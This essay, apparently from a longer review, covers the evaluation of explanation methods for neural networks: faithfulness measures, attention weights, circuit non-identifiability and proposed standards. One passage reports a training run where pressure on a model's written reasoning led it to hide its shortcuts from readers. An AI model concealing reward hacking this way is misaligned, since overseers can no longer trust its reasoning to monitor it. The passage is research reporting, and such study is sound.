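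Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1, and slight noise made it 0 most of the time. Infidelity gave nearly every method the same score. So these two outliers don't seem to reflect a deep disagreement about faithfulness. Infidelity did better in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which introduced a new measure and used it to rank four methods in 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. The new measure's average correlation was 0.43 with infidelity and 0.45 with another established measure. How informative a measure is can therefore depend on the setting.

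This is more agreement than earlier work suggested. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an older study by Tomsett and colleagues found that popular measures correlated weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. But as with concepts, agreement doesn't establish validity, since the five measures that agreed in *DocXEval* all rely on altered inputs. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a plainly wrong kind of heat map that beat leading methods on existing measures. For current language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that deletion tests may be unfair because they remove more information for some methods than for others.

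### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights set how much a layer draws on each position in the text. The model computes them itself, so a researcher can display them as importance scores without estimating anything. However, Madsen and colleagues report that several papers reached contradictory conclusions about whether the weights explain a prediction.

In simplified form, an attention layer computes a weighted sum:

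output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃

The a's are the attention weights and the v's are the values at each position. Suppose "never", "feel" and "characters" have values of −2, −2 and −1 and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The output is −1.4 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −1.9. Swapping the weights of "never" and "feel" leaves the output at −1.9. Critics argue that if two such different heat maps fit the same output, neither can be the explanation for it. They also point out that attention weights often don't match other importance scores.

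Defenders reply that the model used only one of these sets of weights, and that the other describes a calculation that never happened. They add that disagreement with gradients proves little, because nobody has shown that gradients are faithful either.

Both sides are partly right, because they are discussing different claims. The weights record exactly how much the layer drew on each position, but they are a poor guide to how much each word mattered. A position with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if its value vector is zero, and after a few layers the position of "never" also holds information from other words. How misleading the weights are depends on the method. In *DocXEval*, attention-based scores had mixed results for faithfulness, but one of the two attention-based methods was generally among the best of the 13 methods.

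### Counterfactuals and reasons in words

A counterfactual example changes the input so that both the model's prediction and the correct answer change, for instance by turning "best" into "worst". People find such contrasts easy to follow, and running the model confirms that the prediction changes. But the example may reveal little about the particular model, because any competent classifier will label "the year's worst comedy" negative, whether it responds to the single word or to the whole sentence.

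Madsen and colleagues trace the problem to how researchers produce counterfactuals. Polyjuice trains the language model GPT-2 to write edits without using the classifier, then keeps the edits that change the classifier's prediction most. Madsen and colleagues doubt that this method reflects the classifier well. Another method, MiCE, uses the classifier's gradients to choose which words to replace and stops once the prediction changes. It needs fewer edits than a version that replaces random words, which is some evidence that its edits reflect what the classifier responds to.

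Written explanations can depend on the model even less. For a method called CAGE, people explained the answers to common-sense questions, and researchers trained a language model to produce similar explanations. The language model's explanations were nearly identical whether or not it received the answer it was meant to explain. Madsen and colleagues object that the people who wrote the training explanations had no insight into the model whose answers needed explaining, so the language model learns only how people justify an answer.

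Having a model explain its own answers makes a connection possible but doesn't guarantee one. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) took questions that language models had answered wrongly, gave the models the correct answers and had them write explanations for those. As examples in a prompt, these explanations improved later answers more on average than the models' explanations of their own wrong answers. A model can therefore write a useful explanation for an answer it never gave. Dhaini and colleagues also scored models' explanations with two faithfulness measures and found that the measures can disagree substantially. The choice of measure affected which explanations they selected as examples and how much those examples helped.

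Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so the text can influence the answer, but it can still omit important factors behind it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

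During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the decline in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google could detect the omissions because the shortcuts left traces in the solutions, but not every reason a model might leave out does so.

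Measures of faithfulness for written reasoning agree only when they are closely related. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three measures had correlations of at least 0.67 with one another, but two of them measured the same change in probability, one using its logarithm. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared a change in probability after an intervention with three measures that don't involve intervening, such as the overlap between sets of concepts. Across five models and three datasets, the average correlations were between 0.00 and 0.22. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) predicted which of two models would be more faithful, then tested its measures on them. All the measures distinguished the models, but one ranked them in the wrong order.

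*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that most practical uses don't require faithful reasoning, only reasoning that lets an observer identify particular aspects of the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. This is easier to test, because researchers can compare the observer's verdict with what the model does. But a correct verdict doesn't explain why the model behaved that way, and the run at Google shows that training can make reasoning less useful for monitoring too.

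### What concepts add

Concept explanations have an extra difficulty, because somebody must decide what counts as "praise" before anyone can test whether praise mattered. An importance score for "best" refers to a word that appears both in the model's input and on the reader's screen. The concept "praise" has no such shared object, so researchers have to match it to something in the model, such as a direction that responds to praise, and separately to something that makes people think of praise, such as a name or a set of examples.

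Either match can fail while the other holds. The direction for "red" had a clear name but overlapped with the direction for "triangle". The "Brazil" direction was real, but its name was wrong.

Research on grammar shows how easily an explanation can seem to match a model better than it does. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations, much as TCAV learns a direction for stripes. According to Madsen and colleagues, one study gave each word a random tag instead, and probes learned the random tags just as accurately unless the probes were extremely small. A later study found that random tags required a much more complex probe, so measuring complexity can help distinguish real tags from random ones when accuracy is the same.

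One objection is that words have the same problem, but people overlook it because they take the meaning of words for granted, which they can't do with pixels. Much evidence supports this. The models in *DocXEval* receive pieces of words, so Saifullah and colleagues had to combine the scores of the pieces, divide images into patches and choose how to represent a "missing" word or patch. Common words such as "the" dominated the highest scores, which are hard for a reader to interpret. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo that explains credit refusals by grouping related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into one reason that an applicant can understand.

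The objection is right about how people read importance scores. Someone who sees "unpredictable" highlighted will probably assume that the model treats it as praise, and no test of the score supports that assumption. But a wrong assumption doesn't affect the measurement, because researchers can delete "unpredictable" and record the effect without deciding what it means. To delete the praise from a review, however, they must first decide which words express it, and if they decide badly, the test measures the wrong thing.

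Some abstract properties, unlike praise or stripes, avoid this difficulty because a rule defines them exactly. Researchers suspected that language models judge whether one sentence implies another by checking whether the first contains the second's words. They tested this with pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the words overlap but the first sentence doesn't imply the second. BERT got only 17% of these pairs right, compared with 83% on an ordinary test. A computer can check for word overlap, so nobody has to match it to a direction in the network or wonder whether readers understand it differently.

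## Why no measure has become standard

People who say that concept explanations have no standard measure may mean that researchers haven't agreed on one, that nobody has shown that any measure tracks what it is supposed to, or that no such measure is possible. Researchers could agree on a measure that hasn't been validated. If every conference required a deletion test, for example, the test would become standard, but the objections to it would be as strong as before. The lack of a validated measure so far is also only weak evidence that none is possible.

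In 2021, Madsen and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure interpretability. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys published from 2021 to 2025, reports that researchers still don't share a terminology. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

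No measure has been validated for general use, but some have passed narrow tests. SURF gives worse scores to explanations with random importances, and language models find intruders in roughly the same cases as people do.

The claim that no measure is possible needs an argument. Its parts are scattered through the literature, and put together they run as follows:

1. A standard measure needs a reference, or a proven link to one.
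2. A trained network offers no reference, because several different accounts may fit it equally well.
3. The existing measures disagree about which explanation method is best.
4. People need selective explanations, so nobody can maximise both faithfulness and ease of understanding, and different uses weigh the two differently.
5. Researchers tend to introduce a new measure with each new method.

### Checking a measure against a known answer

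To check whether a measure is valid, researchers need some cases where they already know the right answer, or a proven link between the measure and something they can check. Moshkovitz and colleagues make a similar point by comparing research on explanations with deep learning, where methods also came before theory. They argue that developing methods first worked for deep learning because anyone could see whether predictions were improving, whereas research on explanations has no clear signal of progress.

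Researchers can build references to compare explanations against. One common way, according to Madsen and colleagues, is to explain a model simple enough to need no explanation. LIME's developers applied their method, which scores the importance of words, to logistic regression and compared its scores with the regression's own coefficients. But these coefficients can be an unreliable reference, because very different coefficients can produce the same outputs when two features, such as stripes and grass, always appear together.

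Other references include LIBERTy's causal model, artificial activations with known features and language models with planted behaviours. These references exist for constructed cases, and it is hard to apply results from those cases to ordinary ones. CEBaB and LIBERTy both have references, yet they rank similar methods in opposite orders, and a researcher with a third kind of text has little basis for choosing between the two rankings.

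### Several accounts of the same network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria researchers use to accept explanations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of how this can fail. Suppose a network receives a 1 if a photograph contains stripes and a 0 if it doesn't. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. In a common test of an explanation, researchers switch off every unit the explanation leaves out and check whether the output stays the same. The table also shows what happens when a researcher forces one unit to 1 for a photograph without stripes.

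| | Output with stripes | Output without stripes | Without stripes, A forced to 1 | Without stripes, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only B matters" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Both matter" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Neither matters" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four explanations fit perfectly on ordinary photographs. Choosing the shortest doesn't narrow them to one, because A and B are interchangeable. Only "both matter" predicts all the results when the units are forced to 1.

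Méloux and colleagues looked for the same problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible part of the network, or circuit, on its own, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, more than 45,000 in all.

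These circuits had to pass only a test on ordinary inputs, but Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations when they tested with interventions. This time they worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied a step's value from one input into the processing of another and checked that the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the neurons could be matched to their steps in 159 ways.

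Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. No network had exactly one circuit reading.

### When the matching does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result about tests that match an algorithm's steps to a network's activations. Researchers usually allow only linear matches, in which each step corresponds to some directions in the activations. The paper proved that if the tests allow any function, then any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, under a few assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that some activations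 at each layer can produce each output.

These assumptions suggest why the result holds. The activations contain all the information about the input, so a flexible enough function can recover the input, perform the algorithm's step itself and choose activations that lead to the required output. We therefore learn more about the function than about the network from a perfect score.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on a task where Pythia language models read about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and have to name the recipient. They tested an algorithm that first works out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible match, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models perfectly, although these models can't do the task. With a linear match, the fit was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

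The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that it will work on inputs it wasn't fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned match on names that weren't in its training data, it failed, so requiring matches to work on new names would be a useful safeguard. Allowing only linear matches also helps, but it assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that even linear matches sometimes did better than the network itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

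Concept explanations have a simpler version of the problem, because different sets of directions can reproduce the same activations exactly. Suppose a photograph's activations are 3 times a stripes direction plus 1 times a savanna direction. They are also 2 times "stripes plus savanna" plus 1 times "stripes minus savanna". A preference for few active directions may favour one pair, but that preference is an assumption about how the network works.

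### Does this happen in real language models?

Networks that compute XOR are very different from language models, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but they think anyone who claims it does should explain why. Some evidence suggests that it persists. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

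Yavuz used three smaller models and questions that require two steps, such as finding the main character of a film and then that character's enemy. Copying the values of 12 selected neurons from a question about the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the values of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer, so there were two equally good explanations of which neurons produce it. In the other 11, no such pair existed among the selected neurons.

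Researchers also disagree about whether rival explanations really conflict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found circuits that looked different but were interchangeable in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) made a similar check and found that its circuits weren't interchangeable. If rival circuits do the same job, it doesn't matter which one is chosen, but otherwise at least one of them is partly wrong.

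### Why a tie is not a failure of measurement

Researchers can measure how well an explanation fits a network even if several explanations fit equally well. If "only A matters" and "only B matters" fit equally well on ordinary photographs, a test that gives them the same score is working correctly. The lack of a unique explanation is a problem for someone who wants the measure to identify the one true explanation.

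Many people don't need that. Méloux and colleagues point out that one could ask explanations only to be useful for prediction or control, and that physicists live with two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different things but predict the same results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this attitude into a general formula for the error of an explanation e:

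error(e) = average over questions q of D( network's answer to q, answer predicted from e )

A question here is anything that can be answered by running the network, such as what it would output if unit A were 1. D measures the difference between the two answers. Once someone has chosen the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and D, which explanations have the lowest error is an objective matter. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. If at least one explanation fits perfectly, adding questions can reduce but not increase the number that do.

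This is the best reply to the claim that a network offers no reference. The network is a reference for any question we can answer by running it. The effect of swapping one head's state in GPT-2 has a single correct value, but other explanations compete with the claim that gender bias resides in that head. The researcher in the example with A and B knew which interventions would separate the explanations, but finding them in a large network is an open problem. The formula also can't prevent researchers from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation, so the paper asks them to at least declare their choice.

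### What disagreement between measures shows

The measures disagree: CRAFT scores well on deletion and badly on SURF. Simpler tests can also conflict. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons' activity was nearly constant across questions, so they seem to have supplied something the model always needs rather than information about a particular capital.

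The two tests gave conflicting results because they measure different things. Setting the neurons to zero tests whether the model needs them, and replacing their values tests whether they carry information about the particular question. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a similar conflict. Circuits built from large components stayed much the same across inputs but hardly differed between tasks, while circuits built from single neurons differed between tasks but changed from input to input. Consistency across inputs and specificity to a task are both valid criteria, and each kind of circuit does better on one of them.

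Some disagreements come from arbitrary details of procedure. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites a finding that faithfulness scores for circuits are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant choices in how researchers remove components. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit. Standardizing the procedure would make scores comparable, but it wouldn't show that the chosen procedure was right.

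Measures that test different things could each become standard for their own question, and researchers can improve or drop an unstable measure, so neither cause of the disagreement shows that measurement is impossible. The disagreement does show that "the most faithful method" has no clear meaning until someone says which test they mean.

### Selective explanations

Madsen and colleagues take their argument about selectivity from Tim Miller's review of social science research on explanation. People want an explanation to select "one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number of causes". An explanation that people find useful therefore can't reflect the model perfectly.

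Suppose five concepts contribute 4, 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 to a zebra score of 10. If an explanation lists only the largest contributions, their sum is less than 10. The table shows this error, then adds a penalty for each concept the reader has to take in.

| Concepts listed | Error | Error plus 2 per concept | Error plus 0.4 per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
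| 4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

A park ranger who has seconds to look at each photograph might accept the larger penalty, which makes two concepts the best choice. The smaller penalty suits an auditor who has a week to spend on the model, and it makes the full list best. No fact about the network determines the penalty, so a single score that combines faithfulness with ease of understanding can't suit both users.

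But nobody has to combine them. Madsen and colleagues suggest comparing explanations of similar selectiveness by how well they reflect the model. If one method lists the concepts that contribute 4 and 3, and another lists those that contribute 4 and 1.5, the errors are 3 and 4.5, so the first is better for both the ranger and the auditor.

In this argument, an incomplete explanation also counts as unfaithful. However, "Stripes contributed most" is true of this network even though it omits four concepts. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat completeness as a separate property, meaning that the explanation covers enough of the model's behaviour for its intended use. Their example is a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion the radiologist had already found but doesn't help with the diagnosis. If a network relies on only two concepts, a short explanation can be both true and complete.

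### A habit of inventing measures

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* lists eight different tests that came with seven methods for discovering concepts. Even the tests that remove a concept's pixels do so in different ways. ACE's test paints them grey, MCD's fills them in with plausible content, and HU-MCD's masks them. CDISCO came with two tests; one counts the classes whose accuracy falls by more than 80% when pixels turn grey, and the other sets some of the network's weights to zero.

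This pattern doesn't hold for the whole field. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only about 17% proposed a new metric. Since 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, most of those must have used existing tests. The model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 25, but its errors are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

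Researchers still have more incentive to propose new methods than to compare measures, which is slow work. Even an honest researcher who designs a method and its test together can end up with a test that favours what the method was designed to do. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to count the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right. They also found that only 11% of the papers formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. Without that definition, it is hard to tell whether someone else's test is suitable.

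Users exert little pressure for rigor. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked practitioners how they chose a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and 29.4% cited rigorous research. A measure that came with convenient software could therefore become standard before anyone had validated it. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* notes that some proposed metrics don't come with code.

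SURF is a small example of how habits can change, because it compared existing methods instead of proposing another. Agreeing on a bad measure could do more harm than having none, which is a good reason not to settle on one while the field is young. But this doesn't justify testing each method in its own way, since researchers could test a new method with the old measures as well as the new one.

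### What official documents ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) published four principles for explainable AI. A system should give reasons for its outputs, and it should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence is high enough. The reasons should be understandable to individual users, which NIST calls "meaningful", and should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, which NIST calls "explanation accuracy". These last two principles correspond closely to human and functional groundedness, respectively.

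NIST describes these as properties of explainable systems. Requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't specify whether to check it by deletion, with SURF or against the effects of changing a concept, and these checks can give different results. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) wrote in an earlier draft of the principles that different users need different kinds of explanation. They also assessed how well people's explanations follow the four principles, as a baseline for machines.

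The International Organization for Standardization has since published a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254. Its stated scope is to describe approaches and methods for achieving the explainability objectives of stakeholders such as academia, industry and policy makers (ISO, 2025). Like the NIST principles, it leaves room for many measures, and neither document's stated purpose is to prescribe one.

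If a rule required an accurate explanation without saying how to check it, two companies could file different accounts of the same model, each supported by a reasonable analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven defensible choices in how researchers find and test circuits, and traced the effects on a statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The evidence for the statement did not hold up when these choices changed.

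### A list of checks instead of a score

A standard could be a set of minimum checks rather than a number, which would reject bad explanations without ranking the rest. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for papers: a precise objective, claims that an experiment could refute, a suitable test of faithfulness, a concrete use and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability.

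*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a check that is precise enough to become routine. The title refers to a study in which standard methods of analysing brain scans found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. To avoid the same mistake, a researcher applies the explanation method to B randomised versions of the network and computes

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

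If none of 20 random versions matches the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one example, simple classifiers used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. They beat guessing at every layer, but the paper found no layer where their accuracy was distinguishable from that achieved with 100 randomised versions of BERT.

Passing such a check shows that an explanation fits the trained network better than the same method's explanations fit random networks, but not that the explanation is correct. The proposed lists also differ, so researchers would still have to agree on one. That should be easier than agreeing on a score, because nobody has to decide how to weigh stability against completeness. Someone would still have to set the pass marks, which may need to be stricter for a medical model than for one that sorts holiday photographs.

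### Which claim the argument supports

Researchers probably haven't agreed on a measure because their tests answer different questions, their users want different things, and they gain more from proposing a new method than from carefully comparing old measures.

It also supports the claim that nobody has yet validated a measure for general use. Researchers have references for constructed cases, but they have not proven that results from those cases apply to ordinary networks. A measure that gave the same ranking on several very different references would weaken this claim.

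The argument rules out a single score that ranks all explanations for every user, but it doesn't rule out every measure. Sutter and colleagues' theorem comes closest to an impossibility result, but it applies only when the matching function is unrestricted. Méloux and colleagues mention proofs that some questions about a network's internals take an impractical amount of computation to answer. That difficulty may limit how well anyone can find explanations, but scoring an explanation already found can be much easier.

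Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring model relies on gender, and two explanations fit everything observed so far. The auditor needs to choose between them only if they imply different decisions for some application the model could receive. If the auditor knows of such an application, submitting it will show which explanation is wrong. The choice is hard when such an application exists but nobody knows which one it is.
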